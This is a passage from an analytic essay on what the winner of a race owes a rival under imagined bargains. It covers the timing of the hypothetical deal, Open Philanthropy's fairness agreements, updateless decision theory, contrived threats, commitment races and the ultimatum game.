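The two rivals may have made smaller agreements, such as a pact to share a disputed river. These could show whether each side kept its word and how it treated a weaker partner, but they would be much less useful for working out the terms of a deal over everything. If a side values resources logarithmically and holds 10 units, it would give up only about 0.05 units to avoid an even bet of 1 unit. Yet it would accept a guaranteed 100 units over a gamble that yields about 5,000 on average. Its behaviour in small deals would therefore reveal very little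 of the fear that made the large one attractive.

Courts can also force a company to pay, but nobody can force the winner to. Georgia-Pacific paid because a judge ordered it to, whether or not it accepted his account of the imagined talks. The infringement alone was reason enough to make it pay, so nobody had to show that United States Plywood would have paid a similar royalty if their positions had been reversed. Court cases can therefore help the winner estimate how much a deal would have required, but they do not give it a reason to pay voluntarily.

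## Choosing the moment at which the deal is imagined

American patent courts imagine the negotiation taking place just before the infringement began. The winner of the race has no such convention to follow, and what it owes depends on the moment it picks. It could imagine the rivals negotiating on the last day of the race, in the first week, or at a time when neither knew anything about its own prospects.

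### One winner, five different debts

Suppose the winner had a 95 per cent chance of winning on the day before the result. When the rivals first had a way to talk, its chance was 80 per cent. Further back, when both rivals first existed, a well-informed observer would have put it at 60 per cent, and someone who knew only that there would be two rivals would have said 50. Under the Nash solution, the debts are:

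| Date of the imagined talks | Winner's chance at the time | Units it owes | Its score after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows which rival is which | 50 per cent | 5,000 | 3.70 |
| When both rivals first exist | 60 per cent | 4,060 | 3.77 |
| When they can first talk | 80 per cent | 2,150 | 3.89 |
| The day before the result | 95 per cent | 620 | 3.97 |
| After the result | 100 per cent | 0 | 4 |

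This winner does better the later the imagined talks take place. An underdog that won would prefer an earlier date, when the odds were more even, but upsets are less common. Suppose the odds start out even, and news then makes one side an 80 per cent favourite. If the talks come after the news, the winner owes 2,150 units four times out of five and 7,850 units the rest of the time, or about 3,290 on average. If they come before the news, it always owes 5,000. A winner that waits until after the race to pick the date will therefore usually be tempted to pick a late one.

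Before the news, however, both sides would have preferred the early date. An even split is worth 3.70 points to each side, whatever the news is. If they wait, each has an equal chance of getting 3.89 or 3.33, an average of 3.61.

Late bargaining can do more damage when the parties disagree about the facts. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, model experts who want the same results but start from different beliefs. The experts use evidence efficiently if they bargain in advance over how to respond to each possible piece of it. If they bargain after seeing the evidence, they can choose a policy that is worse than an available alternative whatever the truth is. This happens because the Nash solution gives more weight to whoever expects to gain least from a proposal, so the sceptics, who change their minds slowly, hold the group back.

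Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo treat early bargaining as an ideal and accept that planning for every conceivable dataset is often unrealistic. Their result is a reason to imagine the bargaining taking place before the evidence came in, but it doesn't settle how long before.

### Fairness agreements

A charitable foundation faced the same question when dividing up its budget. In 2018, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy described three "worldviews" that its staff found plausible. One favours helping people in the near future. Another also gives weight to animals, which in practice would mean spending most of the money on them. The third favours improving the distant future, mainly by reducing the risk of a global catastrophe.

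Karnofsky doubted that the foundation could compare these on a single scale, because the choice of unit can decide the answer. Suppose you are unsure whether a chicken counts for at least 1 per cent as much as a human or for nothing. If you measure in human lives improved, you will give most of your money to chickens even if there is only a modest chance that they count, because they are so cheap to help. If you measure in chicken lives improved, a human life is worth at most 100 units on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so you will give your money to humans even if there is only a modest chance that the second view is right.

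He therefore suggested treating the worldviews as separate people who each have a share of the money and can make deals. For example, representatives of the near-term and long-term views might agree to move money to the long-term budget if the risk of civilisation collapsing within 100 years rose above some level, and to the near-term budget if it fell below another. Both could expect to gain, because each would have more money when they could do the most with it.

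By 2018, though, the foundation had learned a lot about these risks. Karnofsky proposed that it honour the deal the representatives would have made earlier, when they knew less. If the risks had turned out greater than anyone could reasonably have expected before looking into them, the long-term budget would grow. He called this a *fairness agreement*.

The proposal fits an intuition that Karnofsky illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a dollar spent on campaigns for hens does as much good as improving 5 human life-years, while the best ordinary charities for people need $500 to improve one. Then a rare chance arises to improve 2 million human life-years for $1 million. This is about 1,000 times better than any other way of helping people, but less than half as good as helping hens. Karnofsky thought there was a strong case for taking it anyway. A representative of the human-centred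 view would surely have bargained for that money in advance, had it known that such a chance might arise.

He expected long-term causes to do well under such agreements, because advanced AI seemed to make the present an unusually good time to influence the future, and few other donors were trying. He also admitted the foundation was "quite unsettled" about how to work out what the agreements would have been.

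### A third each, but before knowing what?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation, took up that problem in a 2021 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She imagined giving each worldview a third of the money before anyone knew the relevant facts. If the world then turned out to be extremely safe, and its greatest danger was a one in 10 million chance of destruction by an asteroid, it would seem unfair for the long-term view to keep its third, because its representative would have agreed beforehand to trade money in safe worlds for more in dangerous ones. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added the case of a world that turns out to have no animals except humans.

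These cases are easy because the surprise is so large. In the real world, Cotra could not say whether people should be surprised by the number of animals on factory farms. The number is horrifying, but somebody who understood the economic incentives at the start of the Industrial Revolution might have predicted it. The foundation needs a prior to decide what counts as surprising, and Cotra asked what that prior is.

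Rawls avoids much of this difficulty, as Wiblin and Cotra discussed, because his veil mainly has to hide which person each bargainer will be. His bargainers also roughly agree on what makes a life go better. Worldviews disagree about that, so their representatives cannot compare their prospects on a common scale. Cotra instead suggests hiding facts about the world and asking how much good each view would have expected to do per dollar, but someone then has to decide which facts to hide.

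She considered several dates for the deal. If the representatives had met when large-scale philanthropy began in the 1800s, the representative for global poverty might have asked for extra money in the mid-twentieth century, when poverty was worse and donors could already reach the poor. The others would have asked for theirs roughly now. She preferred to use what the staff had expected in about 2010, and to give more to a cause if progress on it turned out to be easier than they had expected. Wiblin found it odd to privilege the opinions of a few employees in 2010, though we can at least find out what those were, which we can't do for an imaginary philanthropist in 1800.

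Like the choice of date, the choice of which worldviews get a representative is arbitrary. Cotra said that the foundation excludes the view that charity begins at home, for example, because it wants to help people impartially. Wiblin pointed out that without such exclusions, a view could win money just by having low standards, such as by counting help for a single person as a magnificent achievement.

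### Bargaining at the beginning of time

Cotra noticed that imagining the deal at the beginning of the universe, which might seem the least arbitrary choice, would be ruinous for the long-term view. The representatives would not yet know how big the universe was. On the long-term view, a universe with ten times as many stars matters ten times as much, so that view's representative would keep trading money in small universes for money in larger ones.

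Suppose the universe has size 1 with probability 1/2, size 10 with probability 1/4, size 100 with probability 1/8, and so on. Two representatives each control half the money. The first values a dollar in proportion to the size of the universe, and the second values it the same at every size. They consider a deal that gives all the money to the second if the size is a million or less, and to the first if it is greater.

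The second gladly accepts, because it gains in 127 cases out of 128. The first loses its half in every universe of size up to a million, but its gain from universes of size ten million alone is about four times that loss. The first would accept a limit of a billion or a trillion for the same reason. So whatever size the universe turns out to be, the two could have made a deal that leaves the first with nothing in a universe of that size.

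The result depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If a universe ten times larger were always 100 times less likely, most of what the first representative cared about would lie in small universes, and it would refuse all these deals. It gives up everything only if the expected size of the universe is infinite. Cotra compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, in which ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities give a gamble an infinite expected value.

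Wei Dai mentions a similar argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible might behave as though they had already traded their influence here for influence in far richer universes. Dai adds that they may have reasons to reject this argument.

One obstacle is less serious here than it is for the two rivals. A representative that gives up money in this universe needs some assurance that it would have received money in a larger one. The same kind of staff would be dividing the budget in both, so their choices would probably match, provided they existed in the larger universe at all. The weak point is that nobody has a good way to choose the prior.

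Cotra thought it fair to take something, but not everything, from the long-term view on these grounds. She suggested that perhaps a quarter of the foundation's money should follow fairness agreements, and only some of that quarter should follow deals imagined at the beginning of time. She did not say how she arrived at the figure of a quarter.

The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, still divides its money in broadly this way. Its *Worldview diversification* explains that the foundation finds several worldviews plausible and none clearly better than the rest. That is a reason to have separate budgets, but it doesn't provide a rule for moving money between them. Cotra said in 2021 that the foundation had already been informally giving more to causes that surprised it. It is unclear whether the foundation ever calculated a fairness agreement and used it to set a budget.

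### Why an old prior can be a bad guide

An updateless agent has the same problem, since it judges its policies by a prior, and that prior has to come from some point in time. An early prior makes it willing to honour more deals, because more outcomes were still open. But the agent knew less then, and it has to keep judging its policies by that limited knowledge. Each fact it adds to its prior helps it act well in the actual world, but gives it less reason to honour deals for the sake of outcomes that didn't happen. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

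*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows the cost by repeating the counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, and you pay. It then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that you would pay.

If an updateless agent values each extra dollar equally however much money it has, the calculation is the same every week, so it never stops paying. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will feel like fools by the hundredth week. The feeling may be stronger if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because then the other outcome was never possible.

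A second example does not rely on anyone's feelings. Suppose your prior gave a 50 per cent chance that you would be born in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You were born on Earth. An updateless agent with this prior will still refuse Omega, because the lizards would have rewarded that policy, even though they don't exist. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a prior that gives some probability to many strange possibilities, and any of these might contain something like the lizards.

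Demski considers a rule called *Eventual Learning*, under which the agent remains updateless but keeps moving the date of its prior forward. The prior eventually includes every fact, so the agent at some point stops paying for the same toss. A winner that followed this rule and shared its winnings in yearly instalments would eventually treat its victory as settled and keep the rest. That might not matter much with logarithmic values, since the first few hundred units bring most of the benefit. But the rule doesn't specify how quickly the date should move, so a winner could move it at once.

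Demski also suggests letting the possible worlds bargain over how much weight each receives. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times. Under the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero, you maximise the product of your final wealth in the two worlds, which means paying twice. You then have $300 after tails and would have had $20,500 after heads, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and never paying gives 250,000. Demski concedes that the tails world gains nothing from this, so it would agree only as part of some larger bargain.

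A defender of the updateless rule can reply that these agents have a good reason to pay, because their own prior recommends it. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is only as good as the prior. Suppose the designers of an AI system have narrowed human beliefs down to two candidate priors, and know that acting on an even mixture of them would lead to disaster if one of them is right. They would want the system to find out which prior is right and use it. People are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

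A commenter on the post proposed keeping the old prior for physical facts while learning freely about logic and mathematics. This would change what the winner owes if it won because its design for some machine worked and its rival's didn't. If an accident in the factory made the difference, the old odds still apply. But if a mathematical fact meant the rival's design could never have worked, the winner was certain to win all along and owes nothing.

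### Possibilities that nobody had considered

Learning can also reveal that a prior left something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent should then work out what prior it ought to have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and follow the policy that looks best under that prior. It still does not update on ordinary evidence about which possibility is real. They worry that an early AI system might otherwise commit to a policy before it has thought of something important.

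Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice sees what the other driver does before she decides, but he can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. Her best policy against a normal driver is never to swerve, because he will foresee this and swerve himself.

Then Alice sees the other driver keep going. It occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve. If Alice is open-minded, she now asks how likely she should have thought this at the start.

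| Prior chance of a crazy driver | Value of never swerving | Value of swerving if he keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 per cent | −1 | −1 |
| 20 per cent | −2 | −1 |
| 50 per cent | −5 | −1 |

She should swerve if the right prior for meeting a crazy driver was above 10 per cent, but if it was 5 per cent, she should keep going and crash. That is hard to accept, because she can tell that the man in front of her must be crazy. A normal driver would have predicted her policy and swerved. But she is still updateless, and with a 5 per cent prior, never swerving does better on average across all the drivers she might have met.

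An open-minded agent can also be exploited. If Alice would put the chance of a crazy driver at 20 per cent once she thought of it, a normal driver can bring it to her mind by not swerving. She then swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe a version of the rule that ignores new possibilities whenever considering them would make the agent exploitable in this way. They prefer the exploitable version because, by Alice's revised prior, never swerving is worth −2 and swerving is worth −1.

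Suppose the two rivals also overlooked something. An 80 per cent favourite wins and only later realises that the race could have ruined both sides, and that a deal would have removed this risk. One popular principle for revising a prior, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratio between the old probabilities, so the favourite remains four times as likely to win as the underdog. As before, a one in five chance of ruin raises the debt from 2,150 units to about 3,100. But the principle doesn't determine the probability of ruin, and a one in two chance would raise the debt to about 4,000.

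Macé and colleagues report the further objection that discovering a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones. If haste made the race dangerous, realising the danger might also change how strong the front-runner looks. The loser also has an incentive to keep thinking of dangers that would have made the winner keener on a deal. The policy argument gives the winner reason to take account of these dangers only if its rival would have been equally open-minded after winning.

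### Going back before the rule

Macé and colleagues evaluate policies from "time 0", when the agent decides to become updateless. This works for an agent that decides before the race. But a winner that first hears of the updateless rule after its victory already knows the result at time 0, so it owes nothing. It would owe something only if it adopted a prior from before time 0.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, offers a way to do that. The paper concerns agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan, and whom standard decision theory therefore leads to disaster, one choice at a time. Some philosophers had argued that this is no fault in the theory if the disaster happens only to such agents. Meacham suggests rejecting that defence. On Meacham's approach, an agent estimates the credences it had before any evidence and acts on the plan that scores best by them, so it no longer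 matters when the agent adopted the rule.

However, nobody remembers having such credences, and nobody is born with opinions about races between great powers. The agent has to construct them by removing all its evidence while keeping what it knows about good reasoning, and it isn't always clear which is which. Someone might put the richer country's chance of winning the race at 80 per cent because richer countries tend to win such contests. If that generalisation is evidence, the agent has to remove it, and the odds return to roughly even. If it is part of knowing how to reason about contests, it stays, and the winner owes less than half as much as it would at even odds.

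### Comparing the candidate moments

The day before the result is the easiest moment to reconstruct, and choosing it usually leaves the winner owing the least. It suits Omega's coin, which goes from even odds to certainty at once. In a race the uncertainty shrinks gradually, and there is no particular reason to choose the last day over the last hour. A winner who had a 99 per cent chance at the chosen moment owes about 150 units, and one who had a 99.9 per cent chance owes about 22. By choosing a late enough moment, the winner can cancel almost the whole debt.

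A better argument supports imagining the deal at the time when the rivals could first have talked. Delay destroys part of the surplus, so two sensible rivals would have signed at the first opportunity, based on the odds at that time. A winner that wants to forecast the deal should use those odds. What counts as an opportunity is still open to dispute, since a telephone line may have linked the two capitals for years before either government would have dared to use it to negotiate such a deal. Parties that could never have communicated, such as distant civilisations, had no first opportunity.

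Imagining the deal at the time when both parties first existed avoids that problem but creates others. Countries rarely begin at the same time, and a historian could date either one from its independence, its constitution or its present regime. Its early leaders may also have had different aims from its present leaders, and it is hard to see why a government should honour a deal that only its predecessors would have wanted.

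Earlier dates make the debt larger, but they have the advantage of slightly reducing the dependence that the winner needs, from 0.13 on the last day to 0.11 when the rivals could first talk and 0.09 when both first existed. This is because at an earlier date the winner was more likely to end up as the recipient. The reduction holds only if the winner takes the terms and the odds from the same date, since a 95 per cent favourite would have refused an even split.

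Even total ignorance is not neutral, because the result depends on what the parties are ignorant of. If they don't know which of the two rivals they will be, they agree on 5,000 units each. If they don't know which of ten countries they will be, including eight that never entered the race, they agree on 1,000 each, and the winner has to give away 9,000. The policy argument cannot support the payments to those eight, because they could never have won and so would never have had winnings to share. Only concern for them, or a belief that luck should not decide who has what, could justify the payments.

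For a winner that reasons about policies, the first real chance to talk therefore seems the best choice, and any earlier date has to be justified by fairness. The winner should also choose the date before looking up the odds, since it will otherwise be drawn to whichever date favours it.

Parties that are still uncertain can avoid the problem by making an actual agreement, which has a definite date. Cotra pointed out that worldviews could agree now to move money if the risks from AI turn out to be greater or smaller than they seem today. Two rivals at the start of a race could make a similar agreement.

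## Threats, unrequested favours and races to commit

A real agreement limits what each side can demand. An agent that honours deals it never made has less protection, because others can set up situations in which it would have agreed to pay and then ask for the money.

### Favours with a bill attached

Suppose a decorator repaints your fence while you are at work. The job cost him $100 and is worth $300 to you, so he asks for $200, the price you would have reached by splitting the gain equally. If you pay, other tradesmen will hear about it. They will choose which jobs to do and tell you what those jobs are worth, and you may soon be paying $200 for work you value at $150. Paying only for favours you are glad of, as harsimony suggests, would protect you from useless work, but you might still have preferred to spend the money on your roof.

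In American law, such claims fall under *restitution*, the law on when people must return or pay for a benefit they have received. Courts generally don't make people pay for benefits they didn't request. The main exception is for emergencies. A doctor who treats an unconscious accident victim can recover a reasonable fee, because nobody could ask the patient. A decorator who works on a house without asking the owner gets nothing if he could have asked. The doctor receives only an ordinary fee, although a dying patient would probably have agreed to pay far more.

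Gergen (1995), in *A Defense of Judicial Reconstruction of Contracts*, discusses a less typical rescue. A builder's excavation was about to cause a landslide onto a neighbour's land, so he sacrificed his trucks as a barrier. His insurer would have had to pay for the damage to the neighbour's land, so a Pennsylvania court made it pay for the trucks. Gergen points out that the prospect of payment might encourage others in the builder's position to accept a loss that saves someone else from a much larger one. But the builder could not have billed his neighbour, because his own digging had created the danger.

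The emergency exception suits unmade deals because refusing to pay does little harm when the other person could have asked first, since they can ask next time. When nobody could have asked, a policy of refusing to pay means that the favour will not happen. A person who could have asked but did not may also have expected the answer to be no.

For the two rivals, this means finding out why they never signed a treaty. They may have had no way to enforce one, or to discuss one without revealing their research. If neither obstacle existed, their silence counts against the loser, as silence can when a contract leaves out a term.

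The builder's digging has a counterpart in the race. Under the Nash solution, a winner owes about 22 units to a rival that had a one in 1,000 chance of beating it. A third country could therefore enter the race expecting to lose, and afterwards claim that it had insured the winner against an upset, even though its own entry created that risk. If a hundred countries did this and the winner settled with each separately, they would collect about 2,200 units in total.

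The original rival also put the winner at risk by competing, but it would have raced even if winners never paid anyone. The hundred newcomers entered only to collect. This distinction also helps separate threats from offers.

### Threats and warnings

Suppose that before an even race, one side builds a weapon that could destroy all but 1 of its rival's units, and says it will use the weapon if it loses. Without a deal, the armed side's prospects are still worth 2 points, but its rival's fall from 2 to 0, because the rival will end up with 1 unit whether it wins or loses. The Nash solution now gives the armed side about 6,600 units instead of 5,000. If the armed side loses, it can truthfully say that the winner would have agreed to give it this much.

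Some bargaining formulas reward such behaviour directly. The pseudonymous Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, describes one in which each player chooses what to do if talks fail. A player who acquires a harmful option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor suggests counting only the fallback plans that each side would want to follow if talks failed, given what the other would then do. Carrying out the threat at that point would gain the player nothing, so if doing so left them even slightly worse off, the threat would not count. Diffractor admits that there are often several such pairs of plans and no principled way to choose one.

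*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposes a related test for courts. A threat is *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened had the threat been impossible to make. If the act would have happened anyway, the speaker is only giving a warning. To apply the test to an unmade deal, the winner measures its gain against what would have happened if the other side had not tried to influence the winner. Without that attempt, nobody would have fired the weapon, so both sides' prospects return to 2 and the split is even again.

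Elhauge argues that banning warnings would harm both parties, because the damage would happen without either having a chance to prevent it, whereas banning contrived threats leaves the victim unharmed. If the threatener wants a change that would increase the parties' combined value, it can offer the other side a share of the gain. If the change would reduce that value, people who expect such threats will rely less on their agreements, and both sides will be worse off.

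One of Elhauge's examples is a 2010 American health care law that threatened to take away states' existing funding for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, if they refused to expand it. The Supreme Court struck that provision down. Elhauge argues that the threat was contrived because the states would have kept their funding if the government had been unable to attach the condition.

A contrived threat can still be believable. A contractor who withholds work one day at a time may lose money every day but can expect the customer to give in soon. People can also take on debts or commitments to make their threats more convincing. Elhauge still counts a threat as contrived if the person would not have taken these on without the chance to make the threat. The armed side therefore can't improve its claim by showing that it had programmed the weapon to fire automatically.

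The test also makes sense as a policy. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas successful bargaining makes others more likely to offer you mutually beneficial trades.

Sometimes it is hard to say what would have happened without the attempt to influence you. *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a negotiator who makes no threats but needs your help to restrain an army. If the army would have attacked anyway, the negotiator is giving you a warning. But the generals may be eager to attack only because past attacks have brought in money, or the government may have appointed aggressive generals to improve its position in talks. To apply Elhauge's test, you would have to imagine the army's whole history in a world where nobody could profit from threats.

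In another of its examples, two people will both die unless they trade food for water. One might say the default is that both die, and the other that they trade just enough to survive. Almost any terms are better than death, so a trader who demands nearly all the food can say that the other gains. But if neither could have threatened to walk away, they would presumably have traded enough to stay alive, and compared with that, the demand looks much more like a threat.

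### Committing before the other side does

Even without weapons, a side can improve its terms by refusing in advance to accept less. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can push agents to commit too early. The agents he has in mind look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough.

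His basic example is Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. The two rivals face a similar game if each must decide before an even race whether to insist on 8,000 of the 10,000 units. If neither insists, they split the units evenly, and if only one does, the other accepts the remaining 2,000. If both insist, there is no deal and they race.

| Points for A, then B | B is flexible | B insists on 8,000 |
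|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 3.70, 3.70 | 3.30, 3.90 |
| A insists on 8,000 | 3.90, 3.30 | 2, 2 |

If B has already committed to insisting, A does best to be flexible and take 2,000 units. Each side therefore wants the other to learn of its commitment before the other commits. If neither can see what the other has done, insisting is worthwhile for a side that is more than about 86 per cent sure its rival will be flexible.

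Kokotajlo explains that which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not really on clock time. An agent that studies its rival before committing may discover a demand that it does best to give in to. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much, although both sides would do better if they learned more first. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects agents to feel the same pressure to become updateless early. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he could not really bind himself.

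In another of his examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. In the race with an 80 per cent favourite, the favourite gets 7,850 units under the Nash solution and 7,400 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If the favourite insisted on the Nash solution and the underdog on the other, they would lose the whole deal over a difference of 450 units.

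Damaging fights of this kind are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could be more prone to them, since they may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code and prove it to others. Forethought hopes that similar technology could help great powers keep their agreements. They could, for example, hand decisions to AI systems that would punish any breach. But a government could use the same technology to bind itself to an excessive demand.

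The winner of the race can make this problem worse if it bases what it owes on what each side had committed to. Future rivals will then hurry to commit to large shares. A loser may also claim that it had privately resolved to insist on 8,000 units, and nobody will be able to disprove it.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Some people hope that capable agents will avoid such races by aiming for a fair split and sometimes refusing anything worse. The *ultimatum game* illustrates the idea. Adam has $100 and offers Becky part of it. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing.

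If Becky cares only about the money and decides after hearing the offer, she should accept a single cent. Real people usually reject offers below about $30, according to *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*. The post recommends that Adam always offer $50 and that Becky refuse anything less, since people who reason alike will then reach a deal whichever role they are in. A commenter replied that Becky should allow for honest disagreement about what is fair by accepting a low offer with a probability just small enough that Adam gains nothing by making it.

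If Adam offers *x* dollars and she accepts, he keeps 100 − *x*. To hold his average below the $50 he would get from a fair offer, she must accept with a probability below 50/(100 − *x*). If he offers $40, the limit is 50/60, or about 83 per cent. The table uses probabilities slightly below the limit for each offer.

| Adam's offer | Chance that Becky accepts | Adam's average | Becky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
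| $50 | 100 per cent | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $40 | 82 per cent | $49.20 | $32.80 |
| $30 | 70 per cent | $49.00 | $21.00 |
| $20 | 61 per cent | $48.80 | $12.20 |
| $1 | 49 per cent | $48.51 | $0.49 |

Adam does best by offering $50, but Becky still gets something on average if he offers less. The rule would also help the favourite and the underdog. Suppose the underdog thinks the favourite should get 7,400 units and the favourite demands 7,850. Compared with having no deal, the favourite would gain 0.669 points from the first figure and 0.695 from the second. The underdog can therefore make exaggeration unprofitable by accepting the higher demand slightly less than 96 per cent of the time, so the deal fails only about 4 per cent of the time.

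Becky cannot use the calculation to work out what is fair, however. As the same commenter later pointed out, she could use it to demand almost everything. If she decided that her fair share was $90, Adam would keep $10 by meeting her demand. She could make that better for him than offering $50 by accepting a $50 offer less than 20 per cent of the time, because he would then keep less than $10 on average.

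### When the other side does not respond

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this kind of refusal solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other side adjusts its demands in response. Neither is certain. Agents who endorse the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or have learned to bargain against different opponents. They may therefore settle on different ideas of fairness, and one agent's choice to be fair may tell us little about what another will do.

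Becky also cannot assume that Adam will base his offer on her policy. She deliberately fixed it without looking at his, so that he could not exploit her, and he may do the same. If he believes that most people accept low offers, he may commit to a low offer and ignore the few people who often refuse. One commenter replied that you might learn that the other side will reject an excessive demand. DiGiovanni answered that the other side can reason the same way, committing to an excessive demand of its own and expecting you to accept it.

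Open-minded updatelessness helps an agent that committed before thinking of some reasonable way to divide the gains. But DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents may still refuse to take each other's demands into account, because doing so would weaken their bargaining positions. They are then back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's move, and may have different priors about who will swerve.

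This is a problem for the winner of the race because its reason to share is that its rival's choice depended on its own. The rival may have been willing to share only with a side that would also share, but have fixed its own demand at 8,000 units whatever that side thought fair. The winner could have benefited from a deal on those terms, which were worth 3.30 points to it instead of 2. But accepting them would reward the rival for ignoring the winner's views on what is fair.

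DiGiovanni also discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky for reaching a compromise without tossing coins. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, such as 100 points each. It is then willing to accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on until the two sides reach terms they both accept. Because every concession also leaves the other side with fewer points, neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

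DiGiovanni accepts that this works if both sides take part, but thinks one of them may prefer to stay out. Suppose Clippy, an AI system with goals unlike ours, expects its opponent to back down in an ordinary confrontation. If Clippy joins the scheme, the opponent no longer has to fear a costly fight and may demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but Clippy, like the winner of the race, would need reliable evidence of what the opponent would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

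DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. The disagreement is about whether anyone can count on this, especially if AI systems become powerful before they become good at bargaining.

### What the safeguards cost

The rule about unrequested favours holds up well against these objections because the winner only has to find out whether the other side could have asked, not how the other side reasons. However, a winner who follows the rule will turn down some good deals that people failed to make because asking was awkward or they were careless. For example, if Alice's friend had a phone in his pocket but didn't think to call her, she would owe him nothing for tripling his dollar.

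Elhauge's test works when there is good evidence of what would have happened without the threat, but mistakes can do serious harm. Suppose a loser asks for 500 units to restrain an army that could destroy 5,000. Handing over the units lowers the winner's score by 0.02 points, while an attack lowers it by 0.30. If only this case mattered, the winner should agree if it thinks the chance of a real attack is more than about 7 per cent. A policy of refusing whenever the evidence is unclear therefore has to deter many threats to make up for the warnings it ignores.

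The winner can apply the same test to commitments by disregarding any that the other side made only to get better terms. Rivals then have less reason to race to commit. But if the rival would really have shared only on terms that gave it 8,000 units, the winner has to reject the deal, and before the race its policy is worth 2 points instead of 3.30.

Refusing such a demand only some of the time is a way to resist it with a smaller expected loss. At even odds, the unarmed rivals would each gain 1.70 points from an even split, and a side that got 8,000 units would gain 1.90. The other side can therefore remove the incentive to demand 8,000 units by accepting slightly less than 89 per cent of the time. If the demand was fixed in any case, occasional refusal lowers the other side's prospects from 3.30 to about 3.16. If the prospect of refusal would have led to an even split, it raises them to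 3.70. Occasional refusal is therefore better than always giving in if there is more than about a 26 per cent chance that the rival would have agreed to an even split in response. Always refusing would require a chance of about 77 per cent, so DiGiovanni's objection weakens the case for occasional refusal much less than the case for standing firm every time.

The winner can also limit its total payments to protect itself from false claims that pass every other test. With a limit of 500 units, a hundred countries that entered the race in order to lose would have to share that amount with everyone else. If both rivals adopted this limit before an even race, each would give up 0.36 points compared with an even split, but would keep most of the gain from sharing.
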